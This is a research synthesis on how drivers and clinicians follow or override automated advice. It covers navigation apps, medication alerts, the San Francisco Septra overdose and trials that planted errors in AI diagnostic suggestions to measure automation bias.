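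The same problem affects studies in which drivers did see the advice, since the app may recommend the road they would have taken anyway. Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app saved its users 6.5% of their travel time on average. Users who were given a different route from their original one saved 12.5%. If the others saved nothing, the app changed the route for about half its users (6.5 ÷ 12.5 = 52%).

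If an app recommends the route drivers had already planned on half of their trips, and they always take it on those trips, an overall follow rate of 70% means that they switched to the app's route on only 40% of the other trips. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) accounts for this in a mathematical model of traffic, in which only recommendations that differ from a driver's default route give the planner information about compliance.

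Google has since tested the influence of its advice directly, in a six-month experiment in ten large American cities (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). On alternate days, Google Maps directed drivers away from roughly 100 congested stretches of road in each city and towards alternatives that took about as long. This changed the advice for fewer than 2% of trips, but speeds on the chosen stretches rose by around 2%. Only the advice differed systematically between the days, so some drivers must have changed roads because of it. The experiment does not show how often drivers followed the advice, because the same rise in speed could come from many drivers getting new advice and few following it, or from fewer getting it and a larger share following it.

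### Why drivers leave the route or stay on it

Samson and Sumi's drivers considered familiarity more often than any other factor when choosing a route, on 86% of trips. Many would not give up a road they knew to save a few minutes. One driver kept to his usual route if the alternative was two to five minutes faster and switched only to save about ten. Users in Atlanta wanted to save three to five minutes before accepting a change of route.

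Drivers also distrusted detours that made no sense to them, and gave this as a reason for 37% of departures. An app directed one man off a main road, through small residential streets and back to the same road, but he stayed on the main road because he could see that traffic was flowing freely. He also avoided one small road because the app had sent him there several times and he had got stuck in traffic.

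*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) quotes Amazon as saying that its delivery drivers "frequently deviate" from computed routes because they know where to park, when traffic is bad and which stops go well together. For a programming competition, Amazon released the routes its drivers took but not the computed ones, so outsiders cannot calculate how often drivers followed them.

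Some drivers left the route by mistake. One driver in Samson and Sumi's study was told to turn right in 100 metres, faced four corners close together and missed the correct one. In Seoul, drivers on the weekday left the route more often near the start, where many chose their own way onto a main road. On the Sunday they left it more often near the destination, where they missed expressway exits or went to the wrong place near a landmark.

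People follow a device most readily in the places they know least. Most of the drivers in Samson and Sumi's study said they would follow the app completely to an entirely new destination, because they had nothing to compare its advice with. Some started their trips with the directions running in the background and listened carefully only when they reached unfamiliar roads.

The drivers also said they took the fastest recommended route when they were late, whether or not they knew the roads. In the recordings, however, they left the route an average of three times on urgent trips to work, and eight times on the four other urgent trips. Four trips are far too few to support a conclusion, but a driver in a hurry may well accept the fastest route at the start and then leave it at the first queue.

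### Danger or preference

Most of these reasons have nothing to do with danger. Samson and Sumi sorted the 153 departures into overlapping categories. Practicality or good sense, which covers tolls, distance and awkward detours, played a part in 94% of them. The suitability of the road for driving played a part in 27%, but danger probably prompted a smaller share, because this category includes a driver who didn't want to use a busy main road on his way home.

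A few departures look like meaningful interventions. The same driver, a professor in Japan, rejected a shortcut along a narrow local road because it would be dangerous in the dark if anyone was walking there. He could judge the road for himself and was free to take another. Other drivers took a different route when the app directed them to closed roads or to gated estates they could not enter. They corrected wrong advice, but they had little choice, and these cases don't show whether they would notice a less obvious error.

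One woman acted on an instruction that she had recognised as wrong. Her built-in navigation system told her to turn away from her destination. She was visibly surprised and had already asked a passenger to look up the next turn, but she still followed the instruction. The passenger then guided her with the Waze app. This counts as a miss under the definition of the catch rate because she made the wrong turn.

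Drivers who prefer familiar roads can avoid a dangerous route even if they never check the device's advice. A Hickory resident who always took the same way home would not have reached the collapsed bridge, whatever the app displayed. Drivers lack this protection on unfamiliar roads, where they rely on the device most. This is consistent with the previous section, in which many of the accidents involved people from outside the area.

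## Medication alerts that clinicians dismiss

Doctors who prescribe by computer dismiss most of the medication alerts they see, whereas drivers follow most of the instructions from a navigation device. In nearly every study, clinicians overrode more than half of the alerts, and for some kinds of alert they overrode more than 90%. Clinicians do accept other computer advice, including wrong diagnoses. Many of them may be closing alerts unread, so a high override rate does not necessarily mean that they are checking the computer's advice closely.

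### From order to alert

When a clinician prescribes a drug electronically, the software checks the drug, dose and schedule against a set of rules and the patient's record. Some rules list pairs of drugs that interact badly. Others give the highest safe dose of a drug, or name drugs that are risky for people with poor kidney function. If the order breaks a rule, the software displays an alert. Hospitals and software companies normally choose the rules, though a drug company has also paid to influence them in order to sell opioids.

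*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, distinguishes interruptive alerts, which the clinician must respond to, from passive ones, which only appear on the screen. Most research concerns interruptive alerts. The clinician accepts one by changing or cancelling the order, and overrides it by going ahead with the order unchanged. Many systems then ask for a reason, which the clinician picks from a list or types in. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, the most common reasons are that the clinician will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Some clinicians choose "other" and leave the text box empty.

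Most orders do not produce an alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports 39,286 alerts for 374,133 orders over eleven months, or about one for every ten orders. At that rate, a doctor who writes 50 orders in a day would see about five alerts.

### Override rates

Researchers have studied drug interaction alerts most closely. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 studies, found that physicians override 90% of them. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital.

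The 2020 review of 23 studies also covers alerts about allergies, doses, duplicate drugs and other matters, and reports override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The lowest rate depends heavily on which alerts researchers count. It comes from *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017), which examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Becker's Hospital Review gives the override rate in that study as 73.3%, but this covers only allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. The 46.2% figure probably also includes alerts about age, kidney function and the formulary (the list of drugs that a hospital or insurer prefers).

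In an earlier outpatient study by the same group, clinicians wrote about two million orders, which set off 157,483 alerts. They overrode 82,889 of the alerts, or 52.6%.

Most of these rates come from software logs, which record a click but not the circumstances. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues instead watched prescribers at work on three cardiology wards in an English hospital. The prescribers overrode 69% of the 199 alerts, which is well within the range from the logs.

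Clinicians can also ignore decision support by never opening it. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, collected controlled trials of systems that clinicians were free to ignore. They defined uptake as the share of opportunities in which clinicians used or accessed a system. Pooled uptake was 34.2% (confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%).

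The 34.2% uptake figure includes doctors who opened a recommendation and then rejected it, so it is not the rate at which doctors followed advice. The other 65.8% is not an override rate either, because it includes doctors who never saw the advice. Uptake also depends on what a trial counts. It was 26.1% in trials that counted single events, such as alerts, but 65.6% in trials that counted clinicians, who had to use the system only once during the trial to count as users.

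Only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible trials (12.4%) reported uptake. Kouri and colleagues expect that researchers were more likely to report good uptake than bad, which would put true uptake below 34.2%. For the other 388 trials, readers cannot tell whether a disappointing result came from poor advice or from advice that nobody looked at.

### Correct but irrelevant

An accurate drug interaction alert can be useless if the doctor already knows about the interaction. For example, the patient may have taken both drugs for years while the doctor monitored the effects. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* cites a study in which physicians overrode 91.5% of interaction alerts and already knew about 82% of the interactions.

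In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers read the medical records behind 382 alerts and considered 28 of them (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, because they expected these alerts to be the least relevant, so the share is probably lower than for alerts in general.

When most alerts are irrelevant, a clinician who dismisses nearly all of them without examining any will be right most of the time but will miss nearly all the relevant ones.

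Some overrides are certainly deliberate. At the hospital in the password study, physicians who wanted to prescribe a contraindicated pair of drugs had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed every day. The pharmacist explained the danger before the physician decided. Physicians still overrode 111 alerts, or 65.3%. This rate is similar to rates at hospitals where one click is enough, so an override rate alone doesn't show how much thought went into the decisions.

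Other overrides involve little thought. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss alerts that could prevent harm. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, also from 2026, hospital staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart. One had opened the chart for a specific purpose, and updating the patient's resuscitation status, as the alert prompted, was not a priority just then. The log would still record an override, although the clinician dismissed the alert because of its timing and did not disagree with it.

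In *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine qualitative studies, general practitioners complained that there were too many alerts and that short consultations left no time to deal with them. But they also valued the reassurance that they had not missed anything important, and some doubted themselves after ignoring an alert. That reassurance can lead to omission errors if doctors assume a prescription is safe because no alert appeared. Override rates do not include these errors.

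### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers assess whether clinicians were right to dismiss alerts by reviewing a sample of overrides. The studies in the 2020 review used broadly the same procedure. A group of physicians, pharmacists and sometimes nurses wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and published research, and revised them until everyone agreed. Reviewers then compared the patient's chart with the clinician's reason for the override. For example, if a doctor overrode a dose warning because the patient had already tolerated that dose, the reviewers looked for evidence of this in the chart.

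Reviewers who applied the same criteria usually reached the same verdict, with kappa values between 0.79 and 0.97. Across the 23 studies, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. In the outpatient study, reviewers examined 600 overrides and considered about half appropriate, but the share varied greatly between types of alert. The 2020 review gives these figures for it:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
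|---|---|---|
| Preferred drug (formulary) | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode kidney alerts and allergy alerts almost equally often, but they were right far less often about the kidney alerts. Of every 100 alerts of each kind, they rightly dismissed about 71 allergy alerts and 9 kidney alerts, and wrongly dismissed about 6 allergy alerts and 69 kidney alerts. Override rates alone therefore don't show how well clinicians respond to alerts. Nanji and colleagues found the same problem with kidney alerts among inpatients, where reviewers considered about 60% of all overrides appropriate but only 2.2% of kidney alert overrides.

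The 12% for drug interactions is doubtful. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts in American primary care during the same three years and reports the same override rate of 60.2%, so the two studies probably drew on the same alerts. Its researchers identified the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and picked eight overrides at random from each. Even for these clinicians, 68% of overrides were appropriate, according to the 2020 review. Either the two teams used very different criteria or one of the figures is a mistake. Across all the studies in the review, the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0% to 95%. The high kappa values do not resolve these differences, because they measure agreement only between people using the same criteria.

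Reviewers can rate an override as appropriate even if the doctor never read the alert, because they judge whether the decision was right. For example, a doctor might close an allergy alert unread and pick "tolerated before" because it is the first reason on the list. If the patient has safely taken the drug before, the reviewers will find this in the chart and approve the override.

Most reviewers also examine only the alerts that clinicians overrode, which leaves out half of the comparison. Suppose clinicians override 73 of 100 alerts, and reviewers judge 44 of these overrides appropriate and 29 inappropriate. These numbers are close to the inpatient results. Nobody has reviewed the 27 alerts that clinicians accepted, so the clinicians could be skilled at recognising irrelevant alerts or could be dismissing alerts at random:

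| Clinicians | Useful alerts overridden | Useful alerts accepted | Irrelevant alerts overridden | Irrelevant alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise every irrelevant alert | 29 | 27 | 44 | 0 |
| Dismiss alerts at random | 29 | 11 | 44 | 16 |

The skilled clinicians dismiss all the irrelevant alerts and 52% of the useful ones, while the others dismiss about 73% of each kind. A study that reviewed only the overrides would produce the same results for both groups.

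*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* is unusual because its reviewers also examined alerts that doctors had not overridden. These made up 182 of the 382 alerts in the sample. Only 28 of the 382 were relevant, so doctors had accepted at least 154 irrelevant alerts. They may have had good reasons, since changing a prescription is often harmless and quicker than overriding the alert. But researchers cannot assume that clinicians accept only relevant alerts.

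Wrongly dismissing an alert can harm the patient. Five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine), and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, summarises a study of antibiotic prescriptions for which clinicians had overridden an alert. In many cases, the patient received an overdose that caused symptoms.

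### Measuring alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that clinicians pay less attention to alerts after receiving many that are not useful. Writers often treat a high override rate as a sign of it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one had a rule for deciding whether fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a substitute for fatigue. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

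Ray and colleagues argue that clinicians fatigued by alerts would stop distinguishing between types of alert and dismiss them all at similar rates. In one study they discuss, override rates differed considerably between types. Interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, but not the highest override rate overall. The clinicians may have underestimated how serious the interactions were, or the alerts may have presented them badly. The outpatient figures are also hard to attribute to fatigue alone, because clinicians overrode 85% of formulary alerts but only 29% of duplicate-drug alerts, so they can't have been dismissing every alert automatically.

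How a hospital should respond depends on why clinicians dismiss alerts. If they are tired of alerts, the hospital can remove the least useful ones or make the rules more specific. If they are misjudging a particular danger, it would do better to make the severity of the interaction clearer, because removing alerts will not help and may eliminate a warning that somebody needed.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which requires observing clinicians over time. If doctors at a hospital have always overridden 80% of alerts because 80% were useless, the system is badly designed, but the doctors are not necessarily fatigued. If they used to heed nearly all the useful alerts and now heed half of them, the overall override rate would partly hide the problem. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing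 Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, another 2026 review, also warns managers against relying on a single override rate, since an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision.

Alerts can be worth having even when clinicians override nearly all of them. If a system displays 1,000 alerts and doctors change the order after 100, the override rate is 90%, but some of the 100 changes may have prevented an injury. Of the 69 studies in the review, 58 found that alerts improved prescribing. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 less rigorous studies. Alerts about drug interactions helped in only 5 of the 10 studies that assessed them separately.

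*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an American government review, finds moderate evidence that electronic ordering with medication alerts reduces errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries. Both results are averages for systems in use, so they include cases where clinicians dismiss the alerts. They do not show how often a clinician would notice a wrong alert, or a wrong dose that the software presented as correct.

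### The San Francisco overdose

In July 2013, a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco, swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015) gives his name as Pablo Garcia. He had a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections and bowel inflammation, and was in hospital for a routine colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, interviewed staff who had handled the order and reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* and in *The Overdose*, a series of articles excerpted from the book.

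A resident, a doctor in specialist training, had ordered the antibiotic Septra in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Salber (2015), in *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains that a pharmacist asked her to change the dose to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total, but the hospital had configured the software to keep the unit from the previous entry, so it recorded 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed. The result was a dose of 38½ tablets, or 6,160 mg, which implies a weight of 38.5 kg.

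This dose combined a correct number that the resident typed with a unit that the software supplied, and nobody had recommended it. But once she signed the order, it looked like an official instruction from the hospital's computer to everyone who handled it later.

The pharmacist had the next chance to stop the mistaken order. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, describes a rule that no order could go straight to the nurse once the doctor had signed it electronically. On the children's wards, a specialist pharmacist had to approve it first. The resident and the pharmacist were better placed than anyone to notice the mistake, since they had just agreed on 160 mg. In Wachter's account, they ignored the warnings on their screens, as doctors and pharmacists learn to do when alerts are so common.

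Those warnings were correct, and overriding them was inappropriate by any reviewer's criteria. In a log, though, these overrides would look the same as the many overrides of trivial alerts around them. Marginal Revolution's *We ignore robot alarms, do we have to ignore robot alarms?* (2015) quotes figures Wachter obtained on alarms at the hospital. In one month, bedside monitors in its five intensive care units produced 2,507,822 alarms, the great majority of them false. Audible alarms sounded about once every eight minutes at each bed. The boy was not in intensive care, and these alarms did not come from the prescribing software, but they do show what staff at this hospital were used to ignoring.

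The approved order went to a robot that packs tablets in sealed, barcoded wrappers. *The Robot*, another chapter, describes how technicians in the children's pharmacy filled orders by hand, reading each label and pouring pills from a bottle or tearing them from strips. A technician would have had to count out 38 and a half tablets for a single dose. Rough Type, the blog of the technology writer Nicholas Carr, quotes the pharmacist as telling Wachter that the hospital had dropped a pharmacist's check of the robot's work because the machine was so expensive and so accurate. The robot probably was accurate in the sense that it packed what the order specified.

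Carr thinks that a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed the mistake. This is plausible for a dose that filled half a cup, but people also let large errors through when no robot is involved. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes an order for 625 micrograms of digoxin, a heart drug, that should have been for about 62. The pharmacist at a rehabilitation facility received a warning that the order exceeded the maximum daily dose. Hospital policy was to call the doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling. A nurse copied the dose into the medication record, and the patient received ten times the intended amount and died. Ten times the usual dose of digoxin may not have looked strange to the people who handled it, although 38 tablets did look strange to the nurse in San Francisco.

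The nurse told Wachter that the dose had seemed like a lot. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that she had worked at the hospital for ten months and thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the system indicated that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was taking part in a research programme, then unwrapped the tablets and gave them to him.

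Other circumstances made the dose easier to believe. Salber notes that the nurse was filling in on an unfamiliar ward, and that the boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. His illness was also so rare that few nurses would know the usual treatment.

The barcode scan could not have detected this error, although it felt like a second opinion. The system compares the medicine in the nurse's hand with the order in the computer, so it can catch the wrong drug, the wrong patient or a packing mistake. Here the order itself was wrong. The label, the robot's count and the dose on the nurse's screen all came from that order, so their agreement added no evidence that the dose was safe. She needed information that didn't depend on the order, such as a reference book, the boy's earlier prescriptions or a call to the pharmacist.

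The nurse made a commission error. She had the authority to hold the dose and enough time to ask someone, though interrupting a busy superior on an unfamiliar ward is harder than her formal authority suggests. Just after midnight the boy complained of numbness and tingling. He later had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

MDedge, a medical news site, attributes the accident to staff following the electronic record's instructions exactly. That describes the nurse fairly, but the erroneous order reached her only because the resident and the pharmacist had overridden the computer's correct warnings.

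Staff seem to have responded to alerts and barcode matches according to how reliable each normally was. Alerts are usually irrelevant, so dismissing them saves time, and a barcode match usually means that the patient is getting the right medicine. This habit is reasonable, but it catches errors only if something makes staff stop when a case is unusual.

A hospital could instead block the order automatically, with no way to override the limit. Researchers have tested a similar measure with the same antibiotic, whose generic name is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. It interacts with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes a randomised trial of an alert that all but prevented doctors from prescribing the two together. According to the review of 69 studies, the researchers ended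 the trial early because some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others stopped receiving warfarin by mistake. A firm limit on single doses would probably have caused fewer such problems, because doctors sometimes have good reasons to combine interacting drugs but hardly any to give a child 38 tablets of an antibiotic at once.

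## Clinicians given wrong diagnostic advice

Hospital override figures don't show how often clinicians catch wrong advice, but researchers can estimate this by planting errors in a computer's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult the usual reference works and a recommendation from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received unaltered recommendations.

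Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned marks for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against them, and for sensible next steps. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%. Statistical adjustment widened the two gaps to 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points.

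These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed on only three. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, physicians with flawed advice must have averaged about 62% on the three with planted errors, because 76.1 is halfway between 90.5 and 61.7. Their first-choice accuracy would then have been about 29 points lower on those cases.

This figure still differs from the share of wrong suggestions that physicians accepted. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw a planted error, and others may have reached a wrong diagnosis on their own. If every wrong answer on the flawed cases was copied from ChatGPT, and all of them came from the 70% who consulted it, those physicians would have accepted about 55% of the planted errors and caught 45%. Both assumptions overstate acceptance, so they probably caught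 more.

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT. If physicians on their own would have got 62% of these diagnoses right, the unaltered advice raised their accuracy to 90.5% and the flawed advice didn't help but did no harm. The researchers attribute the whole gap between the groups to automation bias, but the averages can't show how much of it came from flawed advice misleading physicians and how much from physicians not having the unaltered advice.

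### Computer readings of electrocardiograms

Some older experiments did include unaided doctors. Many of these experiments used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, because ECG machines have suggested diagnoses for more than 30 years. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) summarises two of them. In one, a 1995 study by Hillson and colleagues, computer readings made primary care physicians more accurate and cut their reading time by a quarter. But the computer gave the wrong heart rhythm on two of the ECGs, and only 24% of physicians corrected it on one and 10% on the other.

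Tsai and colleagues (2003) gave hospital residents two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's reading and one without. Correct readings raised the share of ECGs that residents interpreted correctly from 53% to 68%, while wrong readings lowered it from 57% to 48%. The 9-point drop caused by wrong readings is less than half the 20-point gap between residents' results with correct and wrong readings. Residents did not follow the computer's wrong reading in at least 48% of cases, because they interpreted that share correctly.

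A wrong computer reading can influence a doctor's choice of treatment without changing how the doctor interprets the test. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents considered a single case, and some saw a wrong computer reading with the ECG. The reading had no effect on how they interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others.

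Lindow and colleagues measured how often clinicians catch software errors in ordinary care. From 31 Swedish health centres, they collected every ECG on which the software had reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter during six months in 2016. Patients with these rhythm disorders often take anticoagulants, which prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding. Specialists reread all 988 recordings, one per patient, and found that the software was wrong on 89 (9%).

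Patient records showed what the doctor had concluded in 77 of the 89 cases. Doctors corrected the software in 41 of these (53%) and accepted its error in the other 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, although none had a major bleed. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who gave the right diagnosis every time. If those nine are among the 41 corrections, doctors who decided alone caught 32 of 68 errors, or 47%.

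Two hospital studies that Lindow and colleagues cite found higher correction rates, 76% and 85%, for the same kind of error. All three figures cover only rhythm disorders that the software wrongly reported. They exclude disorders it missed, so they do not measure omission errors.

### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both kinds of error. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe for nine fictional patients, choosing from a list of drugs for each. Every list contained one serious mistake, such as a dangerous dose, and the other drugs were safe. For three patients, alert software flagged the mistake. For another three, it missed the mistake and flagged a safe drug instead. For the remaining three, the students knew the software was switched off. They could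 always consult a standard drug reference, and the researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check every one.

| Alerts | Real mistake missed | Safe drug left out |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The students followed 64% of the false alerts, whereas clinicians in hospitals override most of the alerts that interrupt them. The students had seen only a few alerts and had no reason to start ignoring them.

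The students also missed the real mistake more often when the software did not flag it (78%) than when they knew nothing was checking their work (49%). Lyell and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, with students leaving the search for errors to the software. The false alert may also have contributed, since a student who expected one problem per patient could have dealt with the flagged drug and stopped looking.

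Neither interruptions nor longer drug lists made a measurable difference to either kind of error. However, the students missed almost half of the mistakes when they had no alerts, so even the short lists may have been hard for them. Experienced prescribers would probably miss fewer mistakes and might also recognise more of the false alerts.

### Novices and experts

The best evidence on the effect of experience comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

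| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With right suggestions, the three groups were almost equally accurate. The experts did clearly better than the others only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then they rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly. As in the Pakistan trial, the comparison is between right and wrong advice rather than wrong advice and no advice, so part of each fall in accuracy comes from losing the help of a right suggestion. Some radiologists may also have rejected a wrong suggestion but chosen another wrong category, so the last column gives the minimum share of wrong suggestions that were rejected.

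Experts resisted wrong advice better still in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine readers who checked brain scans for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 19. With so few readers at each level, one unusually confident expert could account for much of that stability.

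Experience has a similar effect outside these two tasks. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment on breast imaging, more advanced residents had far lower odds of being swayed by wrong estimates (odds ratio 0.09), though only 20 residents took part. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. Both findings may have the same explanation. An expert can check a scan by looking at it, but a novice may see nothing in it that contradicts the machine. The novice then has the time and authority for a meaningful intervention but lacks independent information.

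People may also be deferring to advice in general, not to machines in particular, so a trainee who accepts an AI's wrong rating might well have accepted it from a colleague. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by humans but told some of them that it came from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate, whether they believed it came from a human or an AI.

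### Explanations and citations

If clinicians accept wrong advice because they cannot check it, explanations might help. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this by making AI models for chest images systematically biased. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reports that the biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians agreed more with a language model's diagnoses when it explained them, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

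More detailed explanations had mixed results in a larger experiment. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from brief descriptions and scans. One group worked alone, and the others received diagnoses from GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, in one of three formats. The researchers did not plant errors but kept the ones GPT-4 made. They counted a diagnosis as followed when the radiologist's own answer matched it, and gave separate figures for good and bad explanations, which is why some of the results are ranges:

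| Format | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists caught about 70% of the errors in GPT-4's advice when it gave its reasoning, but only 20–37% when it listed five possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses. The reasoning followed a single path, and radiologists who noticed a flaw in it were free to think of alternatives. But they caught about as many errors with hardly any explanation as with the reasoning, so the gap may be due more to the list hindering them than to the reasoning helping them.

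The format also changed which cases GPT-4 got wrong. Its first diagnosis was wrong on seven of the 20 cases in the list format and on four with step-by-step reasoning. Some errors are easier to notice than others, and radiologists would have made some of them unaided. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

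Citations seem to offer a better check, because a physician can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology who used CORA, which answers medical questions and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks. For each of 16 questions, the physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

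In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Physicians did not reliably notice when a passage concerned the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer. The study did not vary the quality of the citations, though, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support for CORA's.

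An explanation or citation is weak evidence that an answer is right, because it generally comes from the same system as the answer or from a search that system ran. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried adding other systems' judgments. Their trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had almost the same design as the one in Pakistan, with 72 AI-trained physicians, six cases and errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined accuracy ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

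Those physicians may have examined the red cases more carefully, as the researchers intended. Or they may have just switched from trusting ChatGPT to trusting the traffic light. To find out which, researchers would have to show a green light next to a wrong recommendation.

### Advice before or after a first judgment

Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice even after reaching the right answer themselves. In Chanda's study, physicians answered before they saw CORA's answer, then abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. An earlier study by Goddard and colleagues, which Lyell and colleagues cite, also found that general practitioners changed correct prescribing decisions after seeing wrong advice.

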